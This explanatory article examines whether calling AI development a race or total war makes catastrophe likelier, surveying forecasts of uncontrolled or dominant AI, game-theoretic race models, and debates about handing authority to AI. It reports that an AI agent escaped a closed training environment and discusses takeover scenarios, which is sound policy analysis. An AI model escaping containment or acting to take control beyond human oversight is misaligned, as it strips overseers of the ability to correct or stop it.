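# Does describing AI development as a race or a total war make its dangers more likely?

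## What it means to call AI development a race or a total war

Politicians, company executives and researchers often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China, and some call it a war. Critics say this language helps cause the haste and conflict that its users warn about. Defenders say the contest is real and the language only describes it.

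The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which sets out the Trump administration's AI policy, opens with the line "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its introduction compares the contest to the space race, as The Hill reported. By contrast, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, advise the US government to work on AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and to "avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose". For the White House, the danger is coming second. Rendall and colleagues worry about that too, but they also worry about a war between the superpowers and about AI that humans can no longer control.

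A government can describe AI development in more than one way. In February 2026 the US and China were both among the 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. According to The National (2026), the declaration's premise is that humanity should share AI equitably instead of leaving it in the hands of a few. That premise is more about benefits than about safety, but it doesn't present AI development as a race.

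A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some facts and choices stand out and hides others, even when the description is accurate. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge thinks it naive to deny that the US and China compete, but objects that a two-player picture leaves out most of the world's countries, which are working on their own ways to govern AI. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, went further, arguing that once people assume a race, they have little room to ask whether anyone should be running it or whether winning it would be good for everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Singer, Bello and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers at two Chinese universities, uses a different frame, treating safety as something that benefits every country, whichever one pays for it.

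### Races, arms races and the prize

Calling AI development a race means treating it as a contest that one side wins by reaching a finishing line first. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, was uneasy with the metaphor because it suggests that there is a finishing line and that the winner gains a decisive edge over the loser.

Most technologies have had no such line. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison may have won that race, but all developed countries now have electricity and the balance of power hardly changed. Similarly, when the US invented stealth bombers, its rivals' planes were only somewhat easier to detect. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or it doesn't. So the word "race" fits AI well if AI has a similar threshold, and rather badly otherwise.

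People who expect a threshold usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap between such AI and humans to the one between people and frogs. That gap could open quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Whoever reached superintelligence first might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.) The result could be a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, whether a state, a group or an AI.

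The outcome of a race depends partly on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A country might win the race and then find that its AI had other aims and was too capable to stop. That would be a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own judgement and that no one can overrule. Governments also use "sovereign AI" to mean a country's control of its own AI industry. *Hope for responsible technological progress*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), uses "sovereign" in this sense. A country can have a great deal of control over its AI industry without coming close to a singleton.

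An arms race differs from an ordinary race because states build up weapons in response to each other, and there may be no finish line. Britain and Germany did this with warships from the 1890s until the First World War. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks the term doesn't suit AI because AI is a software tool, companies build most of it for profit, and nobody can count it the way rivals once counted battleships and missiles. He doesn't doubt that the two countries are competing over AI. Rendall and colleagues see the difficulty of counting AI as a reason for more worry, since two states that can't measure each other's strength may each enter a crisis expecting to win.

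### What the word "war" adds

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Its message to Trump was "America Must Win the AI War", and it linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning the race, so Wang seems to have used "war" and "race" more or less interchangeably.

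Calling AI development a race means something different from calling it a total war. Competitors in a race can be on good terms, and the one who comes second is disappointed. A war is fought against an enemy, and the consequences of defeat depend on the kind of war. In a limited war, a state spends a fraction of its resources on a particular political aim and can give up, as the US did when it left Afghanistan in 2021 with its technological superiority intact. In a total war, such as either of the world wars, a state commits everything it has because it doesn't expect to survive defeat.

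The total war frame describes AI development as a struggle in which losing is intolerable and survival justifies every expense and every risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this frame in 2024 when he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He did not fully adopt it, because he also wanted the US to be ready to use part of its lead to make AI safe.

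The frame can change whether skipping safety tests makes sense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping them would cut a country's chance of losing to its rival by ten percentage points but add one point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Skipping the tests makes sense only if losing is more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. If losing means a smaller share of the world market, it obviously isn't that bad. If losing is as bad as extinction, skipping the tests makes sense even if it adds nine points to the chance of catastrophe instead of one.

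In 2025, the same year he bought the advertisement, Wang joined Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt in giving one of the clearer warnings about where such reasoning and language can lead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials who thought that way about AI would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

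For Roggeveen, the choice of frame depends partly on which past conflict the present one resembles. It mattered enormously who got the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, but he thinks it is less clear that coming second or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War.

### The words and the pressure

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to go faster and take more risk, whether or not anyone calls it a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the standard account, in which countries and companies feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to keep their positions, and each gains in the short run by joining in, but all end up worse off.

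Two companies might race without using the word, or a government might talk constantly about a race that its supposed rival isn't running. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the second has happened. He describes the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that there is a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks), but that it is mostly between American companies.

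The distinction between the race narrative and an actual race goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the risks of both, including cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about these risks, and looked for ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They accepted that the race language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. The paper is conceptual and only five pages long, so it can identify a danger but can't show how large it is.

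Words and competitive pressure are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The pressure a competitor feels depends on what it believes about the others, and some of those beliefs come from what people say. In his slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether the winner of an AGI race could gain an unassailable lead, and adds on the next line, "Beliefs matter" (Future of Life Institute, 2019). If enough people think that first place is worth everything, they may race for it even if they are wrong.

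### Four steps from words to catastrophe

For race or war language to make a catastrophe more likely, four things have to be true:

1. The words change what people believe, for instance about whether a rival is racing or how bad losing would be.
2. Those beliefs change what governments and companies decide.
3. Those decisions change what rivals do.
4. The result changes the chance of a catastrophe.

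The overall effect is roughly the product of the four, so if any one of them is close to zero, the harm is too.

Beliefs often lead to decisions through securitisation, in which political actors come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer how this works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the arms race story as a central American argument against regulating AI, and as one that officials and companies use strategically. If they do, the story may affect decisions even when the people telling it don't believe it, by persuading others or making opposition awkward.

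Describing AI development as a race may affect rivals through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then arms in turn. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence now, but they think it may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* also warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. One remark offers some support for this concern, though it was reported by a writer who opposes the race narrative. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant there said that the plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

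If the rival does speed up, people will take that as proof that the original description was right. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. A group of British experts made this their main complaint in a set of Cambridge essays, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Self-fulfilling prophecies also make the question harder to study, because once both sides are racing, it is difficult to tell a correct forecast from one that came true because people believed it.

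Writers disagree even about whether a race would make AI more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research and to bring more secrecy and looser restraints. Aschenbrenner expected a comfortable American lead to leave more time for that research. The experts brought together in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagreed about whether the greatest source of risk is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

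Defenders of the frame can argue that incentives, rather than talk of a race, drive the speed of AI development, and that the talk is another result of those incentives. Most outside observers in The Hill's account thought the administration wasn't overstating the race or the importance of winning it. The Austrian institute oiip calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the US and China, though not for other countries. If the defenders are right, changing the vocabulary wouldn't slow anyone down. But incentives and talk could both contribute, since even an accurate description of a pressure can add to it.

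### Which evidence bears on which step

No single kind of study covers the whole chain.

| Step | Evidence that can test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words change beliefs | Message tests, in which researchers show people different wordings and compare their answers | A single message to the public is unlike years of briefings to officials |
| Beliefs change decisions | Experiments in which people play out a race; the reasons governments give for what they do | Players have little at stake, and a stated reason may be an excuse |
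| Decisions change what rivals do | Past arms races; the same experiments, on a small scale | There are few cases, and rivals had other reasons to arm |
| The result changes the chance of catastrophe | Formal models | The answer depends on the assumptions, and there is no past AI catastrophe to check it against |

Studies of texts don't fit neatly into any row. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the way people talk about AI as a "barometer" of public and elite opinion, which seems about right. Counting phrases can show who talks about a race, and whether the talk came before or after a change in policy, but not that the talk caused the change.

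The same problem affects much of the other evidence. When a government talks about a race and then cuts safety rules, it does what both the critics and the defenders would predict. Telling the two views apart requires changing the words while keeping the incentives the same, which can be done in an experiment. Historians can't do this, but they can look for a case in which leaders believed in a race that their rival wasn't running, and see how those leaders responded.

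## How the forecast of what AI will do decides which frame looks right

Whether people find "race" a fair or reckless description of AI development depends a good deal on what they expect advanced AI to do. Those who think the first superintelligence will obey its builders have a reason to want their own side to build it, but those who think it will obey nobody don't, however much they dislike the other side.

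The worse coming second looks, the more risk of catastrophe a country can justify taking to avoid it. How bad it looks depends on what life under the rival's AI would be like.

The five forecasts below range from an AI that dominates everyone to one that spreads as gradually as electricity did. Few people are certain of any of them, and someone who finds several plausible may reasonably want a mixed strategy.

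### An AI that nobody controls

The bleakest forecast is that an AI with its own aims comes to dominate everyone, including its builders. For this to happen, AI has to become far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to align it, and people have to notice the problem too late to switch it off. One reason to expect alignment to lag is that an aligned superintelligence is a particular kind of superintelligence, so building one can't be easier than building any kind at all, and is probably much harder.

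In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He worries that AI will soon take over AI research, so that each improvement supplies more and better AI researchers to make the next one. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months. Christiano guesses that it will take between several months and several years.

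If this forecast is right, the natural frame is a shared danger. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the contest between the US and China a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either one finishes. The sensible strategy is then to slow down or stop, preferably by agreement, until alignment research has caught up.

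Some people who take this danger seriously object to treating AI as a conflict at all. They think the long-run future depends almost entirely on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, because everyone will prosper if it is and die if it isn't. On this view, wealth and power matter only before it is built, and only as ways to influence which kind it is. The heads of AI companies don't want to die any more than anyone else does, so if they are making extinction more likely, they must have misjudged the risk. It would make more sense to explain the risk to them than to try to defeat them.

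This view of the companies is perhaps too generous. An engineer can see the danger clearly and still carry on, because resigning would change the outcome very little and may end their career. People who don't want the climate to warm still fly on holiday for much the same reason. The excuse is weaker for the head of a leading company, who has real influence over the outcome. But these people also have a great deal of money and status that depend on their not being convinced of the danger. Explanation will probably persuade some of them, but it looks weak as a strategy on its own.

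Governments don't know whether they could control a superintelligence, and officials who think they probably could will want one. The more vividly a warning describes a machine that could bring down a government in hours, the more that machine sounds like a weapon to get before the other side does, so the warning could encourage the race it was meant to stop.

Defenders of the warning reply that governments don't need certainty to hold back. If physicists couldn't rule out that a new kind of power station would destroy the planet, governments would probably ban it, and a rival's interest in building one would only make the ban more urgent. That seems right, but most people find it much easier to imagine an explosion than a computer program taking over, and nobody has really solved this communication problem.

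The forecast that no side can win removes the reason to race, but it does not always favour peace. A state that was sure any superintelligence would kill everyone would have a reason to use force to stop others from building one, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some people accept this conclusion because they think a state that clearly meant its threat of force would seldom have to carry it out.

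### An AI that serves everyone

In a more hopeful forecast, the AI still dominates the world and still answers to nobody, but its makers have aligned it to humanity at large. It gives everyone a good life whether it is built in San Francisco or Beijing, so developers lose almost nothing by coming second. The best strategy is to take as long as alignment needs and let the most careful developer go first, and AI development is best framed as a common project.

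Some people who build AI hold this view. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was much better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found that many people there considered such a handover one of the better possibilities.

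The forecast's weak point is its assumption that an aligned AI would serve everyone. An AI perfectly aligned to a dictator would serve the dictator, so the forecast also has to assume that the AI's makers would choose to benefit everybody.

There is a decent argument that the people who control advanced AI would treat everyone else well. If AI makes most goods almost free, giving everyone a comfortable life would cost them hardly anything. They would also be safer from rivals than any past ruler, and much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear of losing power. Their staff would have some say too, since it would be hard to find a large team of researchers who would all quietly build an AI to serve a handful of oligarchs.

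This could go badly even if the people in charge aren't cruel. People who no longer need anyone else may stop thinking about them, and an AI that faithfully pursues its owners' interests would neglect them too. Even well-meaning owners would have to decide what a good life is, and many people would be miserable in one government's or one church's paradise. Rulers with nobody to check them also have a poor record. So the forecast may be wrong that it hardly matters who builds the AI, even if it is right about the abundance.

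OpenAI has a different objection, which would apply even if the makers had good intentions. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For anyone who values self-government, living under a kind ruler whom nobody can remove is still a serious loss. Teslo's acquaintance could answer that it is a smaller loss than extinction. But he also thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence from arriving. If he was wrong, a third option is not to build it, or to wait before building it.

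### An AI that obeys one state or company

The case for the race frame is strongest if a dominant AI does what its owner tells it to. The owner would then decide what happens to everyone else, so it would matter greatly who the owner is.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His position, which he called "AGI realism", holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that America must not botch the job. He expected AI to take over AI research, pack perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less, and produce systems that would transform weapons and military planning. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in sensors and guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, when it broke one of the world's largest armies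 in 100 hours of ground fighting. In the words Mateusz quotes, superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage".

Aschenbrenner also made an argument about safety, and it is better than his critics sometimes allow. He thought the most dangerous period would come when AI started to improve itself very fast. A country two months ahead at that point would have too small a lead to pause, while a country two years ahead could. So hurrying now might give the leading country time to be careful later. This works only if that country uses its lead for safety when the moment comes, and if hurrying widens the lead instead of speeding up the rival too.

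Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a less stark "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024. A coalition of democracies would first get ahead in AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the bargain than fighting a stronger opponent.

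The entente is attractive because it ends in a deal rather than a conquest. Amodei compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He has suggested that even a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems can help build better ones. If the entente worked, a race would lead to something like the world in which AI serves everyone, with the democracies setting the terms.

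Mateusz splits the case for racing into four claims. It must be possible to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. It must be good for the US to get it first. The US must be able to do so soon enough to make racing worthwhile. And racing must still be the best option after rivals have reacted. People usually debate the last claim and assume the others, although someone could accept that such an AI is possible and still doubt that the US could build it in time.

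Mateusz doubts it. The US was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose the governments it wanted. The inhabitants of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted outsiders. No state has found an acceptable way to bring them into the modern world, though none has much reason to try. The US also didn't use its nuclear lead to attack Moscow in the 1950s. A lead in AI might similarly disappear before anyone was willing to use it.

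Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let one nuclear power safely disarm another. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, keep systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

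A believer in superintelligence can answer that Fearon is listing the obstacles a human planner would face, and that something much more capable might find a way round them that no human has thought of. A country that offered cures for ageing, or very cheap energy, to anyone who took its side might also not need to invade. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, which makes both points hard to refute but also a poor basis for confidence. A rival might believe them too, and attack before the lead became decisive.

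*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, attacks the entente on different grounds. It points out that a government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive toward other countries, and it judges America's record of threatening other countries to be far worse than China's. It adds that the word "entente" recalls the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war, and that Amodei ignores the security dilemma.

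The distinction between autocratic and aggressive is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, who also worries about what AI would let the Chinese government do to people in China. Past restraint also isn't much of a guide to how a state would behave with no rivals left. But that is true of every state, so Americans have no special reason to trust their own government, or an American company, with that kind of power. Someone who expects AI to allow more complete domination therefore has a weaker case for letting anyone have it.

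### Several powers with short leads

Perhaps nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think AI competition has no finish line. The space race had one, the Moon landing, but military AI keeps improving. The only way to win would be to cripple the other side permanently, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They call this a war of domination and think politicians who want one should say so.

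Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Companies also learn from one another's open releases and by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had sent its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies would presumably steal more if the contest became more serious.

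Their best example, which involves no theft, is OpenAI's release in September 2024 of o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how o1 worked, but everyone else could see from its success that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, having mastered the approach, released R1. By showing what was possible, OpenAI had helped its competitors catch up. It had also moved the contest from computing power, where the US was strong, towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete on more equal terms.

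Mateusz puts the gap between o1 and R1 at only a few weeks, probably because he counts from o1's full release in December rather than the September preview. The gap was short on either count. This is only one case, but Chinese models were still only some months behind American ones in late 2026. Leads among American companies are short too. In November, Zvi (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model had matched Anthropic's on one index of AI capability and was slightly behind on another.

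Arbel and Tokson do consider leads that lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how that rivals can't easily copy, and they think AI knowledge spreads more easily through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. This is plausible for the models but less so for the chips. A country that can't get enough chips may understand a new method and still be unable to use it at scale.

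Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's view. If AI systems can build better ones, whoever starts first might keep extending their lead. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would require exponential growth, while most technologies run into diminishing returns. They also expect the limits to be physical, such as chips, factories and electricity, and China is adding power stations much faster than the US. On this view, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

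Arbel and Tokson could be right that leads will be short in months and still be wrong that a short lead matters little, because the gap in capability also depends on how fast capability grows. If a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Diminishing returns would eventually shrink that ratio, but a leader might not need it to last.

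Which frame looks right therefore depends heavily on how fast AI will speed up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 and is helping the company develop its next model faster. This doesn't show that progress will double every month, because deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish also take time. But it makes self-improvement harder to dismiss than when DeepSeek released R1.

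If leads really are short and don't matter much, AI development fits the frame of a continuing rivalry that no one ever finally wins. Arbel and Tokson want the US to judge AI rules by their costs and benefits, as it does for drugs or cars, and to compete by making AI more useful, reliable and safe. They also think an American lead is worth having, and that the US should keep it by investing in chips, data centres and electricity. They see no conflict between pursuing that lead and making agreements on safety standards.

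Shared capability has dangers of its own. Fearon's main fear about AGI is that small groups will become able to make biological or chemical weapons, not that great powers will go to war. The danger is greater because knowledge leaks, but that is a poor reason to race, since a country that rushes to develop a dangerous capability also helps everyone else get it sooner. Better defences and tighter control of the most dangerous capabilities would do more good than racing.

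### A technology that spreads like electricity

Some people, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to change the world about as slowly as electricity did. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors. If they're right about AI, inventing it first would matter less than using it well, and countries that came second could buy or copy what they needed.

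Arbel and Tokson don't rule out superintelligence, but much of their economic argument suggests that AI will be an ordinary technology. Customers switch between AI models easily and care about price, speed and reliability as well as raw ability, so the first company to release a product struggles to keep its market. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a national lead in AI is much like a lead in any other competitive industry. This forecast leads to a frame of ordinary economic competition and a strategy of training people, helping firms and public services adopt AI, and regulating it like other products.

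The obvious objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI can do research on AI. It already does a good share of the programming at the companies that build it, and those companies didn't need forty years to reorganise. Defenders of the forecast can reply that software companies can adopt AI most easily, and that hospitals, courts and armies will take much longer. Both could be right, since AI might spread slowly through most of the economy while improving very quickly inside a few laboratories. In that case, the slow spread would be weak evidence about whether someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

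### Preparing for the wrong war

Even if superintelligence brings a large military advantage, it doesn't follow that a country should prepare for total war, because most wars are limited. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the US spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there. It might have won if it had committed everything and accepted any number of deaths, but the aim wasn't worth that much to American voters, and better technology wouldn't have changed how much they cared.

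Critics of AGI realism conclude that the US shouldn't design its AI policy around the rare case of a total war. They argue that preparing for such a war looks to a rival much like planning to start one, so the rival will prepare too. Such preparation also encourages a government to build highly autonomous systems, which it would seldom need in a smaller war and which are more likely to escape its control. They would prefer the US to stay economically competitive, favour plainly defensive capabilities, and accept somewhat slower progress in return for safety.

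The critics concede that technology would be critical in a total war. This is a large concession, because Aschenbrenner's argument is about exactly that case. He thought that losing to a Chinese superintelligence would threaten the survival of the free world, whereas a country can lose in Afghanistan and carry on much as before. He could also argue that a superintelligence might let a state win without committing everything. The critics doubt that anyone should be confident of this, and they note that neither side gained such an advantage during the Cold War.

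The limited-war argument is strongest against people who assume that every contest with China is a contest for survival, and weaker against those who have good evidence that the contest over AI is one. Even with that evidence, preparing for total war might bring on the war it was meant to win, so the size of the threat isn't enough to decide which frame to use.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

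In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether humans should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters argue that once a machine clearly drives more safely than people do, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths, and they think the same will be true of curing diseases and preventing disasters.

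Mills relied on unnamed people for the views inside Anthropic, so it's hard to tell how many employees agree. The report also cited Amodei's public remarks. In February he had said that society would want to let AI make decisions when lives were at stake, though he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. And he had argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, which makes the race the reason for giving up some human control.

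Alexandr Wang, who in 2025 had advertised the need to win "the AI War" and now leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

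Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

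Amodei drew a real distinction, though everyone in this argument had something to gain and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. An AI that designs drugs for a government that can switch it off isn't a sovereign AI. But people could hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason, until they no longer had the knowledge or the means to take control back.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect AI to sideline humans. In a lecture at Harvard, he called this a "silent consensus" and said people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject it, and developed the theme in an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).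 His own language about AI seems to have changed. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) confirms that he co-wrote the White House plan, which opens by calling AI a race. Two months after joining OpenAI, however, he gave an interview to Berruezo (2026) titled *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*.

On 30 November OpenAI turned its position into a proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human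 abilities improved. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check on the companies, or what would happen to one that cheated.

OpenAI wants these rules to be shared because a company that holds back alone falls behind. In September, after an AI agent got out of a closed training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". But its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also says that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI therefore treats AI as both a shared danger and a contest. Amodei does much the same, since he favours an entente against China but has also said that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI. These views can be consistent, because someone who thinks that AI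 might escape everyone's control, and also that it might obey whoever builds it, has reason to want both a lead over rivals and limits on AI, though pursuing one can make the other harder to get.

### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Cost of coming second | Frame that fits | Strategy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that nobody controls | None, because every side loses | Shared danger | Slow down or stop by agreement until alignment catches up |
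| An AI that serves everyone | Very small | Common project | Take the time alignment needs, whoever goes first |
| An AI that obeys one state or company | Possibly enormous | Race, or total war if losing looks intolerable | Get ahead, keep chips from rivals, and spend part of the lead on safety |
| Several powers with short leads | Modest, unless self-improvement is very fast | Continuing rivalry with no finish line | Agree on safety standards, build defences, and invest in chips and power |
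| A technology that spreads like electricity | Small and recoverable | Ordinary economic competition | Adopt AI widely and regulate it like other products |

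## What models of a race predict when beliefs about rivals change

How bad it is to come second and how likely the rival is to race are largely matters of belief. Formal models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show whether a change in those beliefs would lead to a different decision. The modeller lists the players, their choices and what each outcome is worth to them, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only its own. These models can't show that a speech changed anyone's mind.

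### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

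The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as in the literal meaning of "Better dead than Red".

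Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team values its own success by e more than a rival's. The cut therefore raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or choose complete safety if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

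With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance falls to about 33% if enmity is 0.75, and to zero if enmity is 0.5. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In this model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams.

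Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. The researchers also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

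When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead allows more safety, although teams in the model get their leads by luck rather than by hurrying.

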